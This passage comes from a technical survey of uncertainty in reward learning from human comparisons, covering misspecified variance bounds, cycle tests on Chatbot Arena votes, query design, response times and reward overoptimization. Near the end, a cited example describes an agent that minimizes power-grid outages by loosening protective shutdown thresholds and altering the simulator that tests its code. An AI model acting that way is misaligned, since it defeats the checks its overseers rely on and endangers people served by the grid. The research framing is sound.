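With 100 labels per pair, a developer would usually conclude that the data are insufficient to tell which item is better, but with 10,000 they would be confident in the wrong answer.

### Which estimators the misspecified bound covers

Quang Vuong showed in 1986 that the sandwich variance is also a lower bound, now called the misspecified Cramér–Rao bound. The bound requires a unique pseudo-true parameter inside the allowed region and an invertible H. Many papers assume it applies to every estimator whose average equals the pseudo-true parameter. Khatib, Harel and colleagues (2026) disprove this with a counterexample in *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound*.

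To put their example in terms of ratings, suppose ten people each give an unbiased numerical rating of one response. One person's rating has an error variance of 0.01 and the other nine ratings each have a variance of 1, but the analyst assumes that all ten are equally precise. The misspecified bound is (0.01 + 9)/100 ≈ 0.09, which is also the variance of the average rating. Using only the most precise rating gives a variance of 0.01, far below the supposed minimum.

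Khatib and colleagues prove that the bound holds for an estimator T that meets two conditions. For a single parameter, with s, H and M now calculated for the whole data set:

- The average of T is θ*.
- The covariance of T with the assumed model's score s is M/H.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (M/H)² ≤ Var(T)·M, so Var(T) is at least M/H². In a correct model M/H is 1, and the second condition becomes the one used to prove the ordinary bound. In the rating example, the second condition requires a covariance of 0.90. The careful person's rating has a covariance of 0.01, so the bound does not apply to it.

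They also prove that if an estimator meets these conditions and attains the bound throughout a range of true parameters, it is the maximum likelihood estimator of the assumed model. So the misspecified bound describes how precisely someone who relies on the wrong model can estimate its pseudo-true parameter. An analyst who knows more about the annotators may do better.

### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

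Xing tested whether any set of rewards could explain real votes, starting with 57,477 comparisons of 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the comparisons, then kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes and took the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The resulting graph has 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent cycles.

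A weighted least-squares fit splits the log-odds into a part that reward differences can produce and a remainder they cannot. The remainder's share of the total squared log-odds, called the cyclic share, was 4.2% in the Arena data.

Chance alone makes the cyclic share positive, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model, simulated new votes from it 2,000 times and recalculated the share each time. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% were below 3.5%. The probability of a share as large as the observed one was 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of 0.007.

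No single cycle stood out, so the evidence comes from the data as a whole. The result remained significant when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It weakened to p = 0.06 when each tie counted as half a win for both models, and it was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes.

The test does not identify the cause of the misfit, which could come from uneven attention or from pooling votes from different people and prompts. Suppose every voter follows the Bradley–Terry model, but half give A, B and C rewards of 6, 3 and 0 while the other half are indifferent. The pooled log-odds are 0.98 for A over B and 0.98 for B over C, but only 1.09 for A over C, instead of their sum, 1.95. The simulation also treats every vote as independent. If some users voted many times, chance could produce larger cyclic shares than the simulation allows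 for.

The misfit is small. The best set of rewards loses 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed vote shares, and about 0.0013 bits remain after a rough correction for noise. For nearly even pairs, this remaining loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.085 in the log-odds, or two percentage points in the choice probability. In the three-item example, the cyclic share is 31% and the loss is 0.06 bits.

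Whether the Arena misfit matters depends on the precision needed. A pair in this data set has about 200 votes, so its directly estimated log-odds have a standard error of at least 0.14, which is larger than the misfit. In the larger Arena data set discussed earlier, indirect comparisons lowered the minimum standard error of a reward difference to 0.04. A similar misfit there would be about twice that, and confidence intervals would often miss a pair's actual log-odds. The ranking of two closely matched models could then depend on which opponents they faced.

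A small cyclic share also gives no information about errors that the cycle test cannot detect, such as a shared taste for concise answers. The Arena test concerns the average performance of whole models, so it does not show how well a reward function fits judgments of individual responses.

### How far errors in the human model distort rewards

An error in the assumed choice probability, like sampling error, distorts the inferred reward most when choices are one-sided. For example, changing the probability from 99% to 98% changes the inferred reward difference by 0.70.

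In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a bound on the reward error that a wrong human model can cause. The bound assumes that the data determine a unique best set of reward parameters and that, under both the true and the assumed model, the log-probability of every choice curves downwards by at least c as those parameters change. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the two models' choice probabilities, so a better human model guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

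For a single Bradley–Terry comparison, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the allowed rewards. With an average divergence of 0.001 (in natural-log units), the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.10 if reward differences never exceed 1. If they can reach 5, the bound rises to 0.55.

The guarantee can fail without the curvature assumption. Hong and colleagues show that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, for any data set, a person's behavior can differ only slightly from the assumed model and still make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their construction changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by accident. In their experiments with simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

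Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They call two reward functions close if they rank policies in nearly the same order, and they find that a slightly wrong model of human choice can lead to a reward function that is not close to the true one. This holds for every model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward, including the softmax rule.

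Reward differences of 0.01 and −0.01 produce choice probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75%, so behavior can be almost the same even when the rankings are opposite. Requiring the reward function to have a fixed overall size does not prevent this, because potential shaping can bring it to that size without affecting behavior.

A slightly wrong discount factor can be just as harmful. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.89. Potential shaping could add 900 for entering some state and −1,000 on the next step, which cancel at 0.90 and leave the person's behavior unchanged. At 0.89 the later loss is worth only 890, so each visit gains 10. Reversing the signs makes each visit lose 10, again without changing behavior. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, leaves large mistakes of this kind possible. They prove the same for errors about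 where actions lead.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and few people have rewards of 900 and −1,000 that cancel. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid some of the problems, if the true reward stays in the allowed set. The guarantee from Hong and colleagues is consistent with their results because it measures distance between parameters, so 0.01 and −0.01 count as close, and because its curvature assumption excludes undetermined directions such as potential shaping.

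A wrong overall noise level in the softmax rule only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest that a wrong model of a person's choices can harm inference more than the person's irrationality does. Assuming that every simulated person was noisily rational made the inferred rewards much less accurate, while the type of irrationality had a far smaller effect when the analyst knew it. In one example, a shortsighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon. An analyst who assumes the person saw both would conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

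### Checking for a wrong choice model

A developer can look for misfit in four steps:

1. **Test cycles.** Collect repeated labels on all three pairs among some sets of three responses to the same prompt. Add the log-odds around each cycle. The variance of the sum is about Σ 1/(n·q(1 − q)), where n is the number of labels on a pair and q its choice probability. In Xing's example the sum is 2.0, and 100 labels per pair give a standard error of 0.42, so the misfit is obvious. Detecting a sum of 0.3 among nearly even pairs at two standard errors takes about 530 labels per pair. With many connected pairs, use a simulation like Xing's to test all cycles together.
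2. **Compare the sandwich and ordinary variances.** Add up the scores for each annotator before calculating M. A large difference indicates correlated labels or another error in the model. Agreement is weak evidence that the model is right, as the three-item example shows. For independent labels on a single pair, the two variances always agree.
3. **Refit on differently sampled pairs.** A correct model has the same target under any sampling plan that identifies it. In Xing's example, the estimated difference between A and B is about −0.12 with 400 labels on each pair. In a separate sample with 1,600 labels on A and B and 400 on each other pair, it is about 0.23. The gap is more than three standard errors. A developer can also give some pairs more weight in the existing data, using the sandwich formula for the standard errors.
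4. **Report the sampling plan and the range of refits.** If the fits disagree, a standard error from any one of them understates the uncertainty. The developer should say which pairs produced the reported rewards and which conclusions changed when the weights did.

These checks can't detect a bias that acts like extra reward for every response with a certain feature. Such a bias passes the cycle test, leaves the two variances equal and gives the same answer under every sampling plan.

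## Choosing queries and kinds of feedback that add information

A developer with a fixed budget can lower the Cramér–Rao limit by choosing more informative comparisons. If no comparison can provide the missing information, the developer has to ask a different kind of question.

### Scoring a set of comparisons

To choose between two sets of comparisons, the developer has to reduce each information matrix J to a single number. Stanford's course materials list three criteria:

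- A-optimality minimizes the trace of J⁻¹, the sum of the variances of the estimated weights.
- D-optimality maximizes the determinant of J, which minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region.
- E-optimality maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of J, the information in the worst-informed direction.

The criteria can disagree. Suppose three sets of comparisons cost the same and the reward has two features.

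| Set | Information about weight 1 | Information about weight 2 | Sum of variances | Determinant | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 0.130 | 1,600 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 0.125 | 400 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 0.182 | 121 | 11 |

Set 1 is D-optimal, set 2 is A-optimal and set 3 is E-optimal. The D-optimal choice does not depend on the features' units, because measuring length in characters instead of words multiplies every determinant by the same factor. The A-optimal and E-optimal choices can change with the units. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) points out that D-optimality requires a positive smallest eigenvalue, since the determinant is otherwise zero. A developer who cares about only one weighted sum cᵀw can minimize its variance bound, cᵀJ⁻¹c, directly.

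### The gain from one more comparison

Let Σ now stand for the matrix J⁻¹, the current error covariance of the weights. The effect of one more label on the determinant follows in four steps:

1. A label on a pair with feature difference x adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to J.
2. The new determinant is det(J)·det(I + p(1 − p)Σxxᵀ), where I is the identity matrix.
3. The matrix Σxxᵀ has rank one, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is xᵀΣx. The second determinant is therefore 1 + p(1 − p)xᵀΣx.
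4. Taking logarithms, log det J rises by

log(1 + p(1 − p)xᵀΣx).

The term xᵀΣx is the variance of the predicted reward difference for that pair. A query therefore scores well when this variance is large and p is near one half, so that even someone who knew the rewards would be unsure of the answer.

Suppose the two features are correctness and brevity. A developer has 400 near-even labels on pairs that differ by one unit of correctness and 16 on pairs that differ by one unit of brevity. J then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, and the lowest standard errors are 0.10 for correctness and 0.50 for brevity.

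| Next query | Choice probability | Variance of the prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness again | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Brevity | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.061 |
| Brevity | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.022 |
| Brevity | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

When annotators split evenly, one more comparison on brevity reduces its standard error by a percentage 24 times as large as one more comparison on correctness would. The brevity comparison loses this advantage only if annotators agree on it about 99% of the time. Another 84 near-even labels would cut the standard error for brevity from 0.50 to 0.20, but for correctness only from 0.10 to 0.09.

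A high gain does not guarantee progress on a particular target. One more label reduces the variance of cᵀw by

p(1 − p)(cᵀΣx)² / (1 + p(1 − p)xᵀΣx),

which is zero if the errors in the target and in the new prediction are uncorrelated. In the example, labels on brevity do nothing for the weight on correctness.

The formula uses p, which depends on the unknown rewards, so the developer can start with p = 0.5 and switch to estimates as labels arrive. For neural reward models, x becomes a gradient, and Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are.

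If the goal is to learn which response in each pair is better, the size of the reward difference matters as well as the variance of its estimate. Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D-optimality ignores where a confidence interval lies. A difference of 3 with a standard error of 0.5 has a clear sign, whereas one of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2 does not, even though its interval is narrower. Their design therefore minimizes the largest ratio of standard error to reward difference. This can require many labels, since determining the sign of a difference of 0.05 to two standard errors takes about 6,400 direct labels.

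### Designs for an image generator and a robot

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) applies these criteria to learning a user's taste in images. Each round has six steps, and at each step the user picks the best of four images. The reward is linear in features from an image-and-text model. If the user is equally likely to pick any of the four images, the information in one choice is the covariance matrix of their features, so a useful set has images whose features vary along the directions in which the reward weights are uncertain.

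Searching every combination of prompts is infeasible. Schacht and colleagues instead choose how often each of four prompt generators uses each word, and set every choice probability to one quarter. The criterion is then concave, so a standard algorithm finds the global optimum. They also prove that the error of the penalized estimate is at most (1 − r)⁻⁴ times the inverse information, with the penalty included, where r is between 0 and 1 and depends on the problem. This factor is 16 at r = 0.5, so the guarantee can be loose.

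In one test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini stood in for users with ten styles. The fitted rewards predicted about 60% of its held-out choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near 60% when training shrank from 50 rounds to 10, while accuracy with randomly chosen prompts fell. No people took part, so the test does not show how well the method handles people who are inattentive or change their minds.

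*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers people who attend to some features more than others when they teach a robot by demonstration. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot then wrongly infers that distance from people doesn't matter. Ordinary active learning starts from this false belief and uses its first queries to correct it.

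The method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps the estimated weights for well-taught features, discards the weights for poorly taught features and sets the weights for irrelevant features near zero. The variance xᵀΣx is then large only for pairs that differ in a poorly taught feature, so the usual information criterion selects those pairs. An explanation also tells the person which features to focus on.

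In simulations of two tasks, the corrected starting belief improved the reward the robot earned by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one configuration. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both improved it more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The study assigned participants their goals and gave the method the correct sorting of features, so it did not test the sorting step.

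If people are directed to judge only the distance to a person, their answers give no information about how much that distance matters relative to the laptop. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the reward from explained queries peaked early and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the respondent's focus as the uncertainty shrinks, but leave this to future work.

### Informative questions that people answer badly

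The gain formula gives high scores to pairs with large feature differences and choice probabilities near one half. The highest-scoring pair may therefore have large differences that cancel out, such as a correct but rambling answer and a charming but wrong one. If people are worse at weighing such differences than the formula assumes, choosing queries by their score selects the questions people answer worst.

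People also struggle to compare pairs that are too similar. In experiments for *DAPPER* (2025), a method for teaching robots skills, people judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. This share fell to zero as the pairs became more different.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, propose a model in which very dissimilar pairs are hard too. Each person has an ideal item, and an item's reward falls with D, its squared distance from the ideal. The person judges D with an error proportional to D itself, so the log-odds of choosing A over B are

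(D_B − D_A) / (σ·√(D_A² + D_B²)),

where σ sets the noise level. With σ = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 give a 71% chance of choosing the better item, but squared distances of 10 and 11 give only 53%. A Bradley–Terry model with a reward of −D would predict the same probability in both cases. Under their model, the best query places two items on opposite sides of the estimated ideal, a moderate distance apart.

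More generally, if β measures attention as in Xing's model, the gain becomes log(1 + β²p(1 − p)xᵀΣx). In the example of correctness and brevity, suppose β is 1 for correctness but 0.2 for brevity. The gain from an even comparison on brevity then falls from 0.061 to 0.0025, which is no more than the gain from another comparison on correctness. Xing concludes that query selection cannot make up for a lack of attention if it leaves attention unchanged.

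One remedy is to choose queries by mutual information, which is how unpredictable the answer is now minus how unpredictable it would be if the rewards were known. A question that everyone answers at random scores zero. This method works only if the assumed model of human answers correctly predicts which questions people find hard.

The evidence from real annotators is mixed. According to Stanford's course materials, strategic comparisons can save 80% of annotation costs. But *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that, with labels from crowd workers, none of the tested methods did better with active selection than with random selection. Its main experiments used simulated annotators who always chose the option with the higher reward. A developer should therefore run a random-selection baseline with real people before relying on a predicted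 saving.

### Standard errors after adaptive selection

Letting earlier answers determine later questions does not invalidate the Cramér–Rao bound, but it can make the usual confidence intervals fail.

Suppose 1,000 pairs are all evenly matched. A developer collects 20 labels on each pair, then 80 more on every pair whose first 20 split 12 to 8 or closer. About 263 pairs get no more labels. Each of these appears to have a reward difference of at least 0.62, although the true difference is zero. The usual 95% intervals miss the true value for about 16% of them, because chance errors in the first 20 labels determined which pairs got no more.

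Jayasinghe and colleagues describe a related problem in school assessment, where adaptive pairing of students' work inflates reliability scores. They include some randomly chosen pairs, which lets them prove that their estimates converge.

Random selection also makes it possible to correct the intervals. Lin, Khamaru and Wainwright (2023), in *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data*, note that many standard estimators do not have normally distributed errors on such data, and restore normality by reweighting the observations. A common method weights each label by one over the probability of asking that question, so a label from a question with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. The developer must record these probabilities and keep them above zero, which rules out the cutoff in the example.

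*Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (2026) proves that intervals based on such weights are valid even if the choice model is wrong, provided the selection probabilities are known. When the model is wrong, the intervals cover the pseudo-true value. It is an open question whether these estimators reach the efficiency bound, so the intervals may be wider than necessary.

### Anchor questions

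Even the best-chosen comparisons cannot determine the level and unit of the rewards. Fang and colleagues determine both with two threshold questions, called anchors, which reveal the mean r and spread s of a response's value.

Precision depends on where the thresholds lie. Suppose 400 people judge one response against thresholds of 0 and 1, and s = 1. If r = 1, the lowest possible standard error is 0.06 for r and 0.07 for s. If r = 3, almost everyone says yes to both questions, and these minimums rise to 0.83 and 0.40. A developer should therefore test the thresholds on a small sample first and move them if nearly all the answers are the same.

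Fang and colleagues tested anchors on four preference data sets with frequent disagreement. With one of these data sets and a small language model, a reward model that learned both r and s scored 73.2% on a standard benchmark without anchors and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. In a separate test, using half the anchor labels reduced accuracy only slightly. The anchor labels came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may reflect what those models had already learned about good answers. Fang and colleagues' error bound depends on the smaller of the two data sets, comparisons or anchors, so more comparisons cannot make up for too few anchor labels.

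### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, widely used in psychology, a person choosing between A and B accumulates noisy evidence. The running total drifts at an average speed v, the reward of A minus the reward of B, until it reaches b (the person chooses A) or −b (the person chooses B). A higher threshold b represents more caution.

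The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), so labels reveal only the product of b and v. The average response time supplies a second equation. The average total at the moment of choice is v·E(T), where T is the response time, and it is also b(2p − 1). Hence

E(T) = b(2p − 1) / v.

A reward difference of 0.5 with b = 0.5 and one of 2.5 with b = 0.1 both make people choose A 62% of the time. But the average response time is 25 times longer in the first case, so labels and response times together can distinguish a weak preference from a strong preference expressed hastily.

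Response times also add precision when b is known. The log-likelihood of one choice and its time T is ±bv − v²T/2 plus a term that does not involve v. Its second derivative with respect to v is −T, so the Fisher information about v is E(T), with time scaled so that the noise has variance 1 per unit time. With b = 0.5, the labels follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

| Reward difference | Information, label only | Information, label and time | Lowest standard error, 400 labels | Lowest standard error, 400 labels with times |
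|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.94 | 0.0475 | 0.153 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.107 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.22 |

Response times add no information when two options are equally preferred, but they add a great deal when one is strongly preferred, because people keep deciding faster as the preference strengthens, even after their choices have become nearly unanimous. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved a corresponding result for linear rewards in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. The error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the developer uses only labels, but only polynomially when the developer also uses response times.

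Response times can also reveal the average preference in a group whose members disagree. In the earlier example, 30% of people prefer A by 5 and 70% prefer B by 1, so the average reward favors A although B wins slightly more votes. With b = 0.5, people who prefer A take less than half as long to answer, on average, as those who prefer B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight for each response time that makes the average of the signed, weighted choices an unbiased estimate of the average reward difference. The method works even if each person is anonymous and answers only once, but it requires everyone to have the same b, which it estimates from the times.

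The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The estimated preferences had a similarity of about 0.998 to an average of individual fits, where 1 is a perfect match. This was a small improvement over the 0.993 to 0.994 obtained without response times.

In Xing's experiment with rotated bars, which recorded 31,854 choices, a participant's choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and its average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Participants judged angles rather than stating preferences.

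Labels can reveal size despite the figure of 0.0001 bits. One label could show little beyond the direction because either bar was equally likely to be better, but repeated labels on the same pair would show how strongly choices favor one bar. Even 0.035 bits is very little. At that rate, identifying the right size among four equally likely ones would take at least 57 answers.

Response times from real annotation work have been less useful so far. *ResponseRank* assumes that faster answers reflect stronger preferences, and uses only the order of each annotator's response times. With simulated times, it needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry reward model. With real times from 227 crowd workers who compared chatbot answers, it performed poorly. Those workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have hidden the connection between speed and preference. Using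 agreement among four annotators instead of response times raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Measuring agreement requires only repeated labels, which developers often reduce to a majority verdict.

Response times cannot reveal a difference that annotators don't notice. If they miss a factual error, the error adds nothing to the drift, and their choices and response times look the same as they would for a real tie.

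### When to ask a new kind of question

When feedback gives almost no information along some direction, the developer needs a new kind of question if no available query would add any, and more or better-chosen queries if some would. To check, the developer can calculate β²p(1 − p)(uᵀx)² for every available query, where u is the direction scaled to length 1. If the largest value is m, n labels add at most n·m information along u. Starting with no information, reaching a standard error of 0.10 therefore takes at least 100/m labels, which is 400 if m = 0.25 and a million if m = 0.0001. If an unknown trait such as attention affects the answers in the same way as the target, the developer should use the effective information instead.

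If every recorded pair has responses of equal length, the developer can generate pairs that differ in length. Comparing responses to the same prompt cannot reveal the overall level of that prompt's rewards, so the developer needs anchors to determine it. Distinguishing lasting disagreement from hidden ties requires repeating questions and letting annotators abstain. If annotators overlook an error, the developer has to change what they see, for example by pointing out the disputed claim and giving them time and sources to check it.

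## Translating error in the reward into error in decisions

Developers estimate rewards to make choices, such as which response or policy to use. A standard error of 0.4 may leave the choice unchanged or make it much worse, depending on which rewards are misestimated and how hard the developer searches for a high score.

### The error in a policy's value

Let g(θ) be a smooth function of the reward parameters, such as the average reward of a fixed policy, and let ∇g be its gradient. As before, s is the score of the whole data set and J is the total information matrix.

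1. If T is an unbiased estimator of g(θ), differentiating its average as in the original proof shows that the covariance of T with s is ∇g.
2. Let u = ∇gᵀJ⁻¹s. The covariance of T and u is ∇gᵀJ⁻¹∇g. The variance of u is the same number, because J is the covariance matrix of the score.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

Var(T) ≥ ∇gᵀJ⁻¹∇g.

The delta method gives the same expression by approximating the error in g as ∇gᵀ times the error in θ. An efficient estimate of θ therefore gives an estimate of g that reaches the bound in large samples.

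If the reward is linear in features, a policy's value is the weighted sum of the average features of its responses. The gradient of the difference in value between two policies, with respect to the weights, is therefore the difference between their average features. In the earlier example, the lowest possible standard errors were 0.10 for the weight on correctness and 0.50 for the weight on brevity. If a new policy gains one unit of correctness and nothing else, the standard error of its improvement is at least 0.10. If it also becomes three units briefer, the minimum is √(0.10² + 1.50²) = 1.50. The same labels give a higher minimum for the second policy because it also changes brevity, and annotators rarely compared responses that differed in brevity.

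### Errors that change no decision

An error that adds the same amount to the estimated reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response is chosen. Some other errors are harmless because the responses are far apart in true reward. Suppose response A is truly better than B by d, and the estimated difference has a normal error with standard deviation 0.5. The developer picks the wrong response with probability Φ(−d/0.5), and doing so loses d in true reward.

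At d = 3 a mistake is extremely unlikely. At d = 0.05 the developer picks the wrong response 46% of the time, but the expected loss is only 0.023. The expected loss is largest at d = 0.38, where it reaches 0.085. In a choice between two responses, it therefore never exceeds about 17% of the standard error.

In a sequence of decisions, some rewards matter much more than others. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tests a learning algorithm that is given the rewards of only some states. The most useful rewards were those along the best paths and those that helped the agent recover after leaving them. When the states were chosen well, the algorithm found nearly optimal policies from far fewer reward labels. It treated unknown rewards as zero or as the lowest possible value. A reward model can instead wrongly give an unfamiliar state a high reward, which would attract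 the agent to it.

### The best of 1,000 responses

In best-of-n sampling, a developer generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1,000 responses have equal true reward, and their scores have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winning score is too high by 0.4 × 3.24 = 1.3 on average. With an error of that size, the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the winner to a typical response 79% of the time, when they would actually split evenly.

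| Number of responses | Average overrating, error 0.4 | Average overrating, error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 0.77 |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels and reduces how much the winner is overrated by about as much as cutting the number of responses from 1,000 to 10. Errors that all the responses share do not affect the ranking. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the winner is overrated by only 0.92 relative to the others.

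Selection is still worthwhile if the responses differ in quality. If their true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the selected response's true reward is 3.01 above average, compared with 3.24 for the truly best response.

The danger is greater when a few responses have much larger errors. Suppose 990 responses have a true reward of 0 and an error of 0.1. The other ten are unlike anything that annotators compared, and have a true reward of −1 and an error of 1. The highest score among the 990 is about 0.32. In 62% of cases, at least one of the ten scores higher, so the developer usually picks a response from the worst 1%.

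### Optimization against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this search, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against them. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

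They measured optimization by D, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized and original policies. The gold reward followed D(α − βD) for best-of-n sampling and D(α − β·log D) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The first formula, fitted to results for up to 1,000 responses, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

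Independent normal errors of equal variance explain the overrating but not the fall in true reward. If true rewards have variance σ² and the errors have variance v, each extra unit of score still raises the expected true reward by σ²/(σ² + v). Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

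More recent work examines how the achievable gain depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that responses have independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of them suit a given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K from the original policy, the average gain is at most

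σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels provide no evidence about responses that were never compared, so the developer in effect chooses the best of about 2pM normal draws. At p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold reward reached by best-of-n sampling grew roughly as √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The test prompts were new, so the reward models must have learned features that prompts share. The theory accounts for this only through p, so the results support the shape of the formula more than the assumption of independent rewards.

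High accuracy on fixed comparisons does not guarantee good results after optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge stories, then used the judges' verdicts to train models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on existing stories than judges that answered at once. But the judges that answered at once produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons.

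The writers' ratings also fell after their peak, by an average of 60 Elo points with quick judges and 130 with reasoning judges. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 130-point lead usually means winning about 68% of the time. The ratings came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes. A different AI judge preferred the stories from writers trained by quick judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, so the quick judges' advantage may not hold for human readers. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference.

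### Why the best value is hard to estimate

Before spending more on training, a developer may want to know how much reward the best policy could earn. The delta method fails for this quantity if two actions tie for best, because the value of the better action, max(r₁, r₂), has no gradient at a tie. Its gradient is (1, 0) when the first action is better and (0, 1) when the second is.

No estimator of the larger of two rewards can be unbiased around a tie when the number of labels is fixed, because its average changes smoothly with the rewards, while the maximum has a kink where they are equal. Statisticians call such a target irregular. If the developer takes the larger of two estimates with independent normal errors of standard deviation e, the result at a tie is too high by 0.56e on average. More data reduce the bias and the standard error at the same rate, so the usual confidence intervals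 stay off-center.

In *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain that the problem is worse when decisions are made in sequence. The value of an action today depends on the best action tomorrow, so the maximum appears at every step. They replace each maximum with a softmax, which is smooth, and derive confidence intervals that do not require a nearly optimal policy.

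Smoothing the maximum also introduces error. For two actions whose values differ by δ, a softmax-weighted average falls short of the maximum by δ/(1 + exp(βδ)), where β controls the sharpness. The shortfall is at most 0.28/β, but a larger β also sharpens the bend where the two values are equal. Lu and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the analyst observes rewards directly. Inferring the rewards from labels would add error.

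### How much information a proxy needs

A highly capable agent can search far more possibilities than best-of-n sampling can. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy (the reward function the agent maximizes) must contain about the true reward function to avoid catastrophe. In one of their examples, an agent tasked with minimizing outages on a power grid loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator used to test its code.

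They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which is at most the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Let q be a number slightly above the value that an agent achieves by maximizing an unrelated reward function. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome, where attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry at least

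(1/a)·[V·log₂(V/q) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward.

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million labels.

A simple case shows where the factor 1/a comes from. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups and the agent can reach only one of them. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy has to identify a good outcome in every group.

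The theorem assumes that:

- the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution;
- the true reward is unrelated to what the agent can attain;
- the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward;
- the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

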